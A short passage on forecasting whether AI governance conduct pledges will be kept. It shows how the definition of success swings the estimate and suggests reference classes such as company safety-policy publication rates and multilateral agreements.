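Neither 0.60 nor 0.80 is a useful estimate for the conduct pledges. These depend on many companies and governments, several of which lose something by complying, and most of the pledges have no deadline. Any estimate also depends almost entirely on how success is defined. None of the seven promises was fully kept, so a strict forecaster would record no successes in seven trials and get an estimate of 0.11. Another might drop the three that are too vague to judge, count the four partly kept promises as successes and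 get 0.83.

Forecasters can do a little better by matching each pledge to similar cases. The obvious starting point for a company's promise to publish a safety policy is that 12 of 20 signatories had done so ten months after the deadline. If many governments must agree on a promised document, the G7 roadmap and the Seoul thresholds suggest a much lower chance of delivery than the AI report does. There is hardly any record of pledges to hold back a valuable model while competitors go ahead, so a forecaster would learn more from asking what the company stands to lose.
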